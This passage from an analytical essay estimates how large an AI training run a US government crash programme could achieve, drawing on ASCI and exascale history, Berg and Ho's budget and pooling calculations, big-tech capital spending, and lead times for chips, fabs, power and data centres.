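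| June 2001 | ASCI White, 7.23 teraflop/s | Charles Schwab, 0.80 teraflop/s | 9.1 |

Around 2000, the slowest machine on the list was getting about 1.5 times faster each year. At that rate, the ratio of 4.4 in 2000 put ASCI 3.6 years ahead of companies (ln 4.4 / ln 1.5), and the ratio of 9.1 in 2001 put it 5.4 years ahead (ln 9.1 / ln 1.5). A simpler check gives a similar answer, since no company had a 1 teraflop/s machine on the list four years after ASCI Red.

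Most of the lead came from buying more processors. ASCI White and Schwab's 2001 machine used the same IBM processor at the same speed, but ASCI White had 8,192 of them and Schwab's had 768. The government bought about eleven times as many and got nine times the performance. Schwab, a stockbroker, could presumably have ordered a bigger machine but had no use for one.

These estimates could be too low or too high. ASCI's orders probably helped IBM improve the machines it sold to everyone, so the other buyers might have been slower without the programme. But some other agency might have bought a teraflop machine sooner if ASCI had not existed. The classified Cray computer that ranked second in the world in late 1997 also belonged to the US government, and it already had about three-quarters of ASCI Red's original speed.

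The lead also lost its value quickly. By 2001 a cluster of 1,024 ordinary Pentium III processors at the oil company Shell ran at more than half of ASCI Red's original speed. The Department of Energy had paid to have that computing power several years sooner, which was worthwhile because it had a specific use for the machines and didn't need to sell anything to other users. ASCI Red was still among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers when it was retired in 2005.

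In AI today a ninefold lead would be worth only about 1.4 years, because frontier training compute grows so much faster.

### Exascale

The next big target was 1 exaflop/s, a million times the speed of ASCI Red. In July 2015 President Obama created the National Strategic Computing Initiative to coordinate work on faster computers across ten departments and agencies. It brought little new money. For 2017 the administration asked Congress for $318 million, about 90% of it for the Department of Energy, and critics complained that it mainly gathered existing programmes under a new name.

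The Department of Energy did most of the work through its Exascale Computing Project, which spent about $1.8 billion over seven years on software and hardware research. The department also bought three machines for roughly $500 million to $600 million each. In late 2016, officials expected the first to be running by 2022, and Frontier, at Oak Ridge, met that date. HPE (2025), which built Frontier, reports that its machines ranked first on eight consecutive TOP500 lists, starting with Frontier in June 2022 and continuing through November 2025.

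Aurora, another of the three machines, shows what can go wrong. The Department of Energy ordered it in 2015 as a smaller computer, due in 2018 and based on a planned Intel processor. Intel then cancelled the processor, and the department changed the order to an exascale machine with a different design. Aurora didn't pass 1 exaflop/s until 2024, two years after Frontier.

The size of the programme's lead over other countries is unclear. Germany's JUPITER reached 1 exaflop/s in November 2025, more than three years after Frontier. China's first exascale entry on the TOP500 list, LineShine, took first place in June 2026. But insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) notes that China already had several machines of about that speed and had stopped submitting them. Reports of these machines go back to 2021, so the United States may have had no lead over China.

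The TOP500 list is also misleading for comparing the Department of Energy with companies, because companies now put most of their computing power into AI data centres and rarely submit those to the list. In TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the fastest company machines belong to the Italian oil company Eni and to Microsoft, at 0.57 and 0.56 exaflop/s, which would put the department at least four years ahead. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that only 27 new machines joined the November 2026 list, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. The same article puts the power use of El Capitan, the department's fastest computer, at about 30 megawatts. Colossus 2 uses roughly thirty times as much.

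The government could get years ahead in the 1990s because few others wanted machines that large. In AI it would be starting from behind.

### Weather forecasting

Public demand can also help create a new use for computers, as *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes for weather forecasting. In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney made the first computer forecasts on ENIAC, which the US Army had commissioned during the Second World War. The work took 33 days and nights. A 24-hour forecast needed about 24 hours of computing, which was too slow to be useful, but the work showed that the method could succeed.

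In 1953 the US civilian, Air Force and Navy weather services set up a joint unit to produce forecasts every day. It installed an IBM 701 in 1955, which made the weather service one of IBM's first computer customers. The early forecasts were disappointing, but the unit kept issuing forecasts, and by 1960 they were starting to beat those made by human forecasters. Weather services remained large buyers. Britain's owned the third-fastest computer in the world in November 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *THE Top 10 Computing Powerhouses* (1997).

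Sweden built the BESK computer because the United States planned to restrict computer exports. BESK was briefly the fastest machine in the world, and Sweden used it to begin daily computer weather forecasts a year before the United States did. In the 1960s the United States relaxed its controls, and competition from IBM destroyed the Swedish computer industry.

Japan and Britain acquired their first weather computers in 1959. Japan bought an IBM 704 and issued operational forecasts that year, while Britain bought a domestic Ferranti machine that was about forty times slower by Yang's figures and didn't issue operational forecasts until 1965. The slow computer was one reason for the delay, but British researchers had also chosen a more demanding model of the atmosphere, and the head of their programme was unenthusiastic about replacing forecasters. In 1965 a new director gave the staff a month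 to start, and they met the deadline.

### Buying more or betting on a design

The programmes that got results early mostly bought more of something that already worked. ASCI's engineers had the difficult task of making thousands of processors work together, but the processors were already on the market and Intel had built similar machines. The Fifth Generation project needed new hardware, new programming languages and a new approach to AI, and all three had to succeed. If each had had an even chance, independent of the others, the chance of all three succeeding would have been one in eight.

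Custom designs can succeed when the designers know the technology and the customer knows what it wants. Japan's Earth Simulator, built for climate research, led the TOP500 from 2002 to 2004 with specialised processors from NEC, which had been making processors of that type for years. LineShine also uses a custom processor, but it is less suited to AI, which can use less precise numbers than most scientific simulations. On a test that allows lower precision, LineShine runs only 3.6 times faster than on Linpack, while El Capitan runs 9.2 times faster than on Linpack and overtakes LineShine.

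An AI crash programme that bought Nvidia or Google chips would be more like ASCI, so its hardware would probably work. But it would need a much larger share of the world's chip supply. ASCI Red used fewer than 10,000 processors when the world was buying about 80 million personal computers a year, so Intel could supply them without making other customers wait. The 2e29 FLOP run that Berg and Ho describe would need about 30 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

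## From a budget to a training run

Berg and Ho estimated the size of that run in two ways. Their budget estimate calculates how many chips a given amount of public money would buy. Their pooling estimate assumes that one project uses all the chips American buyers were likely to own by the end of 2027 anyway. The first programme would need hundreds of billions of dollars in new spending, while the second would need control over hardware that companies had already paid for.

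### Buying the chips

The budget estimate assumes $244 billion a year for three years, the 0.8% of GDP that Berg and Ho attributed to Apollo:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2e10 FLOP/s per dollar × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spend for three years | 3 × $244 billion | $732 billion |
| Set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware | × 0.8 | $586 billion |
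| Allow for chips improving 30% a year | 3 becomes 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 | Equivalent to $779 billion at 2025 prices |
| Convert dollars to speed | × 2.2e10 FLOP/s per dollar | 1.7e22 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers |
| Switch to 8-bit numbers | × 2 | 3.4e22 FLOP/s, or 17 million H100-equivalents |
| Allow for the time chips spend waiting | × 0.4 | 1.4e22 FLOP/s in practice |
| Run for 100 days | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.2e29 FLOP |

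The price-performance figure works out at about $45,000 per H100. The chip alone cost about $34,000, so the difference presumably covers servers and networking.

Berg and Ho describe this run as about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, but 1.2e29 FLOP is about 5,700 times GPT-4's 2.1e25. The figure of 10,000 fits Berg and Ho's headline run of 2e29 FLOP. An earlier Epoch AI report on scaling to 2030 counted 1e29 FLOP as 5,000 times GPT-4. The discrepancy matters little, since training compute grows by that factor in about four months. Some of the increase over GPT-4 comes from switching to less precise arithmetic, because the chips that trained GPT-4 had no 8-bit floating-point mode.

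The dates are a bigger problem. Berg and Ho published in July 2025, and a 100-day run has to start by September 2027 to finish that year. That leaves a little over two years to buy chips, not three. Two years of spending would give 6.8e28 FLOP, a bit more than half the published result.

### Pooling the chips

The pooling estimate begins with the hardware already installed in the United States. Berg and Ho valued it at $99 billion by multiplying Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2023 and 2024 by the US share of the world's AI compute and writing off the value evenly over four years. They then extrapolated Nvidia's sales to project American purchases of about $230 billion a year. Together, the installed hardware and new purchases would come to about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

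They say that these chips could do about 3e29 FLOP in 100 days. With the 40% utilisation used in the budget estimate, the figure is lower:

27 million × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.9e29 FLOP

The chips would have to run at 64% of peak speed to reach 3e29, but Berg and Ho assume 40% even when they calculate the project's electricity use. Their headline estimate of 2e29 is close to the corrected pooling figure, although they don't explain how they chose that estimate.

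Annual spending is similar in the two estimates. The pooling estimate gives a larger training run because it includes chips that companies already own and uses a higher figure for computing per dollar.

An Apollo-sized budget would buy about as much hardware as American companies were expected to buy without it. If chipmakers couldn't produce much more, the government would mostly be outbidding those companies for the same chips. Both could buy the full amount only if production roughly doubled.

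### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time in the budget estimate gives these results:

| Change | Size of run |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2e29 FLOP |
| The run lasts nine months instead of 100 days | 3.2e29 |
| Each H100 costs $34,000 instead of $45,000 | 1.6e29 |
| Chips improve 49% a year instead of 30% | 1.4e29 |
| Chips reach 30% of peak speed instead of 40% | 8.9e28 |
| Spending lasts two years instead of three | 6.8e28 |
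| The budget is 0.4% of GDP instead of 0.8% | 5.9e28 |
| The run uses 16-bit numbers | 5.9e28 |
| The run gets 36% of the chips instead of all of them | 4.3e28 |

How fast chips improve has little effect over three years. The length of the run and the share of the chips it uses matter far more, and the programme's managers would choose both. A nine-month run would have to start by early April 2027, before much of the hardware had arrived, so it would gain less than the table suggests.

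Berg and Ho's formula has no term for the share of chips used in a run, so it puts every chip on one run, which no developer is known to do. The 36% comes from a rough calculation for xAI's Grok 4. According to Epoch AI, xAI's main site, Colossus 1, had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of 2025. At 40% of peak speed, these could have done about 1.4e27 FLOP in 100 days. Grok 4 took about 5e26, or 36% of that. Developers need the other chips for experiments, failed attempts and other models.

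A government could insist on a higher share, but it would be taking a larger risk on a run hundreds of times bigger than any developers have disclosed. Berg and Ho acknowledge that trial runs take time, and suggest this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than expected. A careful programme would scale up its runs in steps, and each step would use up some of the time before the deadline.

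### An earlier forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a more ambitious forecast in June 2024 in "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", chapter IIIa of *Situational Awareness*, his essay on the race to build AGI. He started with the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which he put at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years.

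| Year | His forecast for the largest cluster | Largest single site built or planned |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 100 megawatts | Colossus 1, with 100,000 in September 2024 |
| 2026 | 1 million, 1 gigawatt | Colossus 2, with 1.5 million |
| 2028 | 10 million, 10 gigawatts | Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million projected for January 2028 |
| 2030 | 100 million, 100 gigawatts, over $1 trillion | Beyond Epoch AI's current projections |

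The forecast for 2026 has held up well. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2's power at 1,246 megawatts in one edition of its data and 946 in another, both close to 1 gigawatt. The forecast also assumed growth of about 3.2 times a year, close to the 3.3 times a year by which the record has grown since 2024. If that pace continued after Hyperion, a site would reach 10 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2028.

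The forecast for 2030 looks much less likely, at least for power. A 100-gigawatt cluster would use more than a fifth of the electricity that the United States generates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated past growth and projected that the leading machine of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports faster growth, with the power record doubling every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, today's record of 1 gigawatt would rise to about 20 gigawatts by mid-2030, a fifth of Aschenbrenner's figure. Computing capacity could get closer to his forecast, because he assumed that each H100-equivalent would still need a kilowatt, and newer chips need less.

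Aschenbrenner underestimated how fast companies would spend. He expected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, but investment is already close to $1 trillion a year. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which scored his predictions in May 2026, also credits him with seeing early that power would be the main constraint.

He guessed that $100 billion or less would probably be enough to reach AGI, and that the trillion-dollar cluster would train and run whatever came next. Berg and Ho, using newer data, find that a data centre of the size expected around 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than he had estimated.

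### What private companies are spending

By October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects during the year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon planned $220 billion, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. In January, their plans had totalled a little over $640 billion.

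*How Much Is $646 Billion?*, by the investment firm Apollo, puts that sum at about 2% of US GDP. By that measure, the October plans come to about 2.3%, between five and six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports a higher consensus forecast among investors, roughly 3% of GDP every year from 2027 to 2029. Slok compares this with the telecoms boom, which peaked at 1.2% in 2000, and the housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% in 2005.

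These percentages are easy to misread. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) warns that comparing individual companies' spending with GDP is generally a bad idea. The companies build all over the world and import much of the hardware they install in the United States. Some of their spending is also unrelated to AI.

A rough calculation can estimate how much of the total buys AI hardware on US soil:

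1. Start with $730 billion, the middle of the companies' October range.
2. Remove Amazon's warehouses and other non-cloud spending. Amazon's cloud business accounted for about $51 billion of its $79 billion in the third quarter. If that share holds all year, about $650 billion is left.
3. Remove buildings. Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure money on servers and networking equipment that quarter. Applying this to all four companies leaves about $425 billion.
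4. Remove spending abroad. Epoch AI puts the US share of the big cloud companies' capital spending at about 70%, which leaves about $300 billion.

That is about 0.9% of GDP. This is probably a little high for these four companies, because some of the servers do ordinary cloud computing, but it omits every other company. Juniewicz's estimate from national statistics is similar, at 0.8% of GDP for the first quarter of 2026. It covers purchases of computers above their 2015–2022 trend, along with data-centre construction and networking, all in the US. It therefore includes buildings and other companies, but predates this year's steepest increases in spending.

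The four companies alone are therefore installing about as much AI hardware in the United States this year as an Apollo-sized budget would pay for. The stock of chips has grown faster than Berg and Ho expected. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and growth in spending suggests two to three times as many by the end of 2026. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's database of AI supercomputers. If that share holds for all AI chips, the country will have 24 million to 36 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, so it could already have the 27 million expected for the end of 2027.

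### What public money would add

Adding $244 billion a year to worldwide AI spending of about $1 trillion would increase it by roughly a quarter. Capital spending by the big cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year, and at that rate the market grows by a quarter in about five months.

The public money would make more difference to a single project than to the total. One year of Apollo-sized spending in 2027 would buy about 7 million H100-equivalents at Berg and Ho's prices, or five times the capacity of Colossus 2. A 100-day training run on all of them could use about 5e28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The comparison is loose because most of OpenAI's spending is on renting chips, but no AI developer has yet spent at the rate a government could.

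Companies are currently held back by supply, not money. Microsoft cut its 2026 plans by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, says demand still exceeds supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips has risen by about 30% this year. A government would bid in the same market, and its orders would push prices up further. If chip prices rose by 30%, the budget estimate would fall from 1.2e29 to 9.1e28 FLOP. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they leave out price effects. They also note that a national project might come about during a war, for example over Taiwan, when Nvidia would be less likely to be able to supply all the chips.

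Public money would become more important if private investors lost confidence. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September, down 70% from the year before. It was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the latest quarter. A government could keep construction going through a market crash, which no company could do. So far, though, companies are still raising their spending plans. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, puts SpaceX's planned spending for 2027 at $278 billion, mainly for its Colossus data centres. This is more than Berg and Ho's annual budget for the whole country.

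Governments can also spend far more than the United States did on Apollo. Situational Awareness notes that the United States borrowed more than 60% of its GDP during the Second World War, which would be over $17 trillion today. A wartime government could easily outspend the whole AI industry. The formula assumes that chips increase in proportion to dollars, so it would then predict an enormous training run, but chip factories and power stations can't expand that quickly.

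### What consolidation adds

Consolidation could produce a larger run without any new chips. Berg and Ho estimate that it would give a national project four or five times as much compute as the largest private one. If both used the same share of their chips for their biggest run, the national project's run would also be four or five times larger, which is roughly a year's growth at the current pace.

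The factor depends on whose chips the project gets. This table compares several possible pools of chips at the end of 2025 with what OpenAI alone used. The last column shows the largest training run possible on each pool in 100 days at 40% of peak speed, if the chips were used for nothing else.

| Pool | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1 | 1.2e28 FLOP |
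| Five best-supplied developers | 6.1 million | 3.5 | 4.2e28 |
| All running AI chips in the US, if it has 75% of the world's | 12 million | 7 | 8.3e28 |
| All running AI chips in the world | 16 million | 9 | 1.1e29 |

Berg and Ho's factor is reasonable for a project that took over the leading developers and some of the country's other chips. It would be too low if the government could use every chip in the United States, but most of the gain over the leading developers would then come from chips that currently do other work.

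Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the five best-supplied developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30%. Most of the rest has little to do with frontier models. Google uses about half of its capacity for cloud customers, either renting it to them or serving them its own models. Meta needs many of its chips to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Smaller AI companies and developers of image, video and robotics models use some of the remaining compute.

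Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government could therefore reach most of the chips by dealing with five American companies. But customers have already booked much of that capacity under long contracts, and some of the chips are abroad.

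Some forecasters doubt that any single actor could gather most existing chips. A plausible guess is that even the US government could get no more than about 30% of them, or about 6 million of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. That is roughly as many as the five leading developers used. It would also be hard to justify putting them all on one run straight away, since a failure would waste months of very valuable computing time.

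The best reply is that a government wouldn't need to take many existing chips. When the world's stock doubles or triples in a year, half to two-thirds of the chips at the end of that year are less than a year old. A government with first claim on new production could therefore build up a very large share within a year or two. It would still be taking chips that companies had counted on. Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, though these cover more than chips.

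Compute has already begun to consolidate without government help. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Dividing that by Colossus 1's chips alone gives $50,000 per H100-equivalent a year, which overstates the price because it leaves out the Colossus 2 chips. Even at that rate, renting the 6.1 million H100-equivalents that the five developers use would cost about $84 billion for 100 days, a third of Berg and Ho's annual budget. Developers would probably want much more to give up the chips their products and research depend on, but renting would still cost less than buying the hardware for one large run.

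Consolidating compute will become less valuable if the leading developers' compute keeps growing faster than everyone else's. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two largest developers start with 20% of the world's compute and theirs quadruples every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. By then a government would gain little by pooling the rest, because one or two companies would already have most of the world's compute.

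Chips brought under one owner would also still be spread across many sites. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's data-centre database together hold only about 44% of the world's AI compute. The chips are also of different kinds, mostly Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's, and a single training run across all three would be very difficult. A consolidated project could more easily move products and experiments onto scattered or unusual chips, and reserve the largest sites with matching chips for training.

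## Chips, power and construction time

A bigger budget speeds up a crash programme only if suppliers can turn the money into more chips, buildings and electricity before the deadline. That depends on lead times, the delays between ordering something and being able to use it. Chip factories, called fabs, use lithography machines to print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. Some fabs make processors and others make memory. A packaging plant joins the two into AI chips, which go into a data centre that needs a large supply of electricity.

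### Lithography machines

The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that ASML sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. Epoch AI estimates that delivery takes 12 to 18 months, but the wait is now longer. ASML expects demand to exceed its output in 2027 and 2028, and some customers want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

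Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports that ASML planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown much faster, about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Better chip designs explain part of the difference. AI chips have also taken a growing share of the world's advanced wafers from phones and other products, and that source of growth will eventually run out.

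For the next two years, extra money would mostly move one buyer ahead of another in the queue. ASML does sell upgrades that let machines already in factories process more wafers, though, and these are quicker to get than new machines. It is also considering a larger expansion for 2028 because its customers are winning long-term commitments from their own customers. A government guarantee could strengthen the case for expanding, but the extra machines would arrive in 2028 at the earliest.

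### Chip factories

Epoch AI estimates that fitting new machines into an existing fab takes about two years, and that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five. Construction takes two and a half to three years of that, and permits and preparation take most of the rest. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024, in line with Epoch AI's estimate.

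Public money can speed up fab construction. Japan paid a large share of the cost of TSMC's fab at Kumamoto, where builders worked around the clock, and production started about three years after the announcement. But that fab makes older and simpler chips. Even if a government saved a year or two on a leading-edge fab by clearing permits and paying for night shifts, a project that began at the end of 2026 would probably not produce chips before the second half of 2029.

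A quicker option is to change what existing fabs make. TSMC makes phone and computer processors on the same advanced production lines as AI chips, and a buyer who paid enough could persuade it to make more AI chips instead. Processing a wafer takes a few months, so the extra AI chips could arrive within a year, but there would be fewer processors for phones and computers.

### Memory and packaging

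Those extra processors would be useless without memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can move between them quickly. Only three companies make it in large quantities: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. High-bandwidth memory uses roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so when these companies shifted production towards it to serve AI, ordinary memory became scarce and expensive as well.

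Manufacturers are responding to the shortage. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects its sales of equipment to memory makers to rise by about 75% in 2026. But a new memory fab also takes years to build and bring into full production, and memory companies are wary of expanding too far because prices have repeatedly collapsed after booms. A government could reduce that risk by promising to buy their output for several years, but in the short run it could get more memory only by outbidding other customers.

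Packaging is probably the easiest step in making an AI chip for a crash programme to expand quickly. TSMC packages AI chips by joining processors and memory on a thin layer of silicon, and its shortage of packaging capacity held back Nvidia's sales in 2023 and 2024. TSMC then roughly doubled that capacity in each of two successive years, which was possible because packaging doesn't need EUV machines.

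### Power plants and grid connections

American power plants of 100 to 1,000 megawatts have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI expects two to three years for plants that serve AI, because developers will pay to remove delays. That looks optimistic for a new order if *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* is right that the backlog for gas turbines runs into the early 2030s and that a transmission line takes about a decade to build. A typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years, including permits and studies of its effect on the grid.

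Developers have good reason to pay more to get electricity sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a gigawatt of servers typically costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If that hardware loses its value evenly over four years, leaving it idle for a year wastes $7.5 billion. Berg and Ho estimated that gas power costs about $1.1 billion per gigawatt. A company could pay several times that price and still save money if it got electricity a year earlier.

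This is why some companies use generators instead of waiting for the grid. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* notes that Colossus, xAI's first large site in Memphis, relied on mobile generators because the local grid couldn't supply enough power. Money did shorten the wait there, but mobile generators also need manufactured turbines or engines, so one company's purchases can make others wait longer.

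### Building the data centre

According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior, installing the server racks and connecting them takes 150 days after the roof is on, or longer if cooling or power isn't ready.

xAI's Colossus data centre shows that a determined builder can move much faster than usual. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* claims that the company built it in 122 days, when others had quoted 24 months, and doubled it in another 92. xAI avoided much of the construction by starting with an empty factory, and it used generators instead of waiting for a grid connection. A crash programme could look for similar buildings, though few would suit a site ten times larger.

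Companies already have a strong financial reason to hurry. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* gives the example of a 60-megawatt AI site whose annual return falls from 17.1% to 12.6% if it opens three months late, and to 8.8% if it opens six months late. Government payments for speed would add to this incentive, but a government can also remove obstacles that companies can't.

### Do bigger projects take longer?

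Epoch AI argues that lead times lengthen as projects grow, by about a year for every tenfold increase in a developer's compute. Larger purchases run into slower parts of the supply chain:

| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
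| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The argument also depends on how investors behave. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to pay for a tenfold increase and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next one. Longer lead times make them wait longer to find out. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing about 2.2 times a year. On that trend it would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI estimates about 2035 after adjusting for lead times.

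If each tenfold increase in spending added one year, the cluster would be delayed by only about two years, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases. Epoch AI gets a five-year delay by letting delays accumulate from one step to the next. A crash programme could avoid much of this delay, since a government can order the second step before it knows what the first will earn. It would still have to wait for fabs and power plants to be built. Epoch AI says that political will and heavy spending could shorten lead times, but that there is little evidence on how much.

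Sites finished since then provide a partial check. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when five sites would reach 1 gigawatt of total power, including cooling. Its later data, from September and November 2026, cover only the power of the computing hardware. The dates below therefore use estimates of total power, which add Epoch AI's default allowances of 20% for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and 40% for SpaceXAI. Abilene reaches about 1 gigawatt in November 2026 with either allowance.

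| Site | Forecast for 1 gigawatt | Date on the later data | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | About 0.76 gigawatts in June 2026 | Not there yet |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | January 2027, projected | 8 months |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |

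Some of these delays may reflect changes in Epoch AI's estimates. Even so, companies finished gigawatt sites within the lead times that Epoch AI expected. Colossus 2 took about 16 months and Abilene a little under two and a half years. Meta's Hyperion may pass 1.5 gigawatts in January 2028, according to the September data, well before the late 2029 or 2030 date that Epoch AI projected in its lead-time analysis.

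The predicted slowdown hasn't appeared in spending. OpenAI's compute spending is now growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI. The slowdown may be starting to appear in the largest sites. The power of the largest site has been doubling every ten months, but the biggest site that Epoch AI expects in 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, will have only 2.4 times the power that Colossus 2 had in June 2026, which is a doubling every 18 months. The projection leaves out sites that nobody has started, and Colossus 2 shows that a company could still finish one by then if it began in early 2027.

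### Could one national cluster get enough power?

Berg and Ho argue that a national project wouldn't run short of power for a while. They estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. Power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants in 2027, and the government could direct that capacity to the project.

Their calculation assumes that chips running at 40% of their peak speed also use 40% of their rated power. It works roughly like this:

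1. A server with eight H100s needs 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. For 27 million chips, that comes to 34.4 gigawatts.
2. Cooling and other overheads add 10%, for a total of 37.9 gigawatts.
3. Newer chips do more computation per watt. Berg and Ho assume a 40% improvement each year, which reduces the total by about half, to 18.5 gigawatts.
4. Multiplying by 0.4 gives 7.4 gigawatts.

The last step is a mistake because the 40% measures how much useful arithmetic the chips complete, and a chip waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity. If chips drew 80% of their rated power on average, the cluster would need 14.8 gigawatts. The power supply also has to cover the moments when all the chips are working at once, so 18.5 gigawatts is the safer figure for planning. That is more than three times New York City's average use.

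Data from actual sites support the higher figure. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts for 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 630 watts each. At that rate, 27 million would need 17 gigawatts for the computing hardware alone. Amazon's chips at New Carlisle need about 1.8 times as much power for the same computing speed, so a pool that included many of them would need more. Cooling could also add more than 10%, since Epoch AI allows 20% to 40% for it at peak. On Berg and Ho's chip figures, that allowance would bring the total to 20 to 24 gigawatts.

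The planned gas plants would therefore cover less than half of the cluster's needs. Berg and Ho's alternative was to expand the site at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, and draw electricity from nearby plants. They calculated that this would take only about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, beyond what developers had already planned for the sites. At 18.5 gigawatts, the shares rise to about 10% and 29%. Pennsylvania could hardly divert that much without cutting off other users or importing a lot of electricity.

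Time would be a harder constraint than cost. At Berg and Ho's price, 18.5 gigawatts of gas plants would cost about $20 billion, and double that would still be a small part of three years of Apollo-sized spending. But Epoch AI expects the five largest sites by 2028 to have about 9 gigawatts between them for computing hardware, so one site with twice that combined total by the end of 2027 looks out of reach.

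A project could avoid the problem by running for nine months instead of 100 days. It would then need only about 37% as many chips, and so about 7 gigawatts, but it would have to start much earlier. Alternatively, it could link several sites, which developers have so far done only below frontier scale. Most chips that companies already own have electricity where they are, so a pooled project that left them there would need little new power. Berg and Ho recognise this, and describe a single cluster as the worst case for power.

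Japan, France and Britain would have less generating capacity to draw on. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30 gigawatts would be about 25% of Japan's capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, so an 18.5-gigawatt cluster would take about 15%, 31% and 55%. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, finds that Europe's publicly reported large AI data centres combined seem to have less computing power than New Carlisle.

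### What held projects back in 2026

In February, Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, expected 30% to 50% of the data centres due to open in 2026 to open late or never. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that developers had planned 140 projects for that year, with a total demand of 16 gigawatts. Only 5 gigawatts were under construction. Sightline blamed power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment. TechSpot reported that developers had scheduled more than 25 gigawatts for 2027 but were building less than 10.

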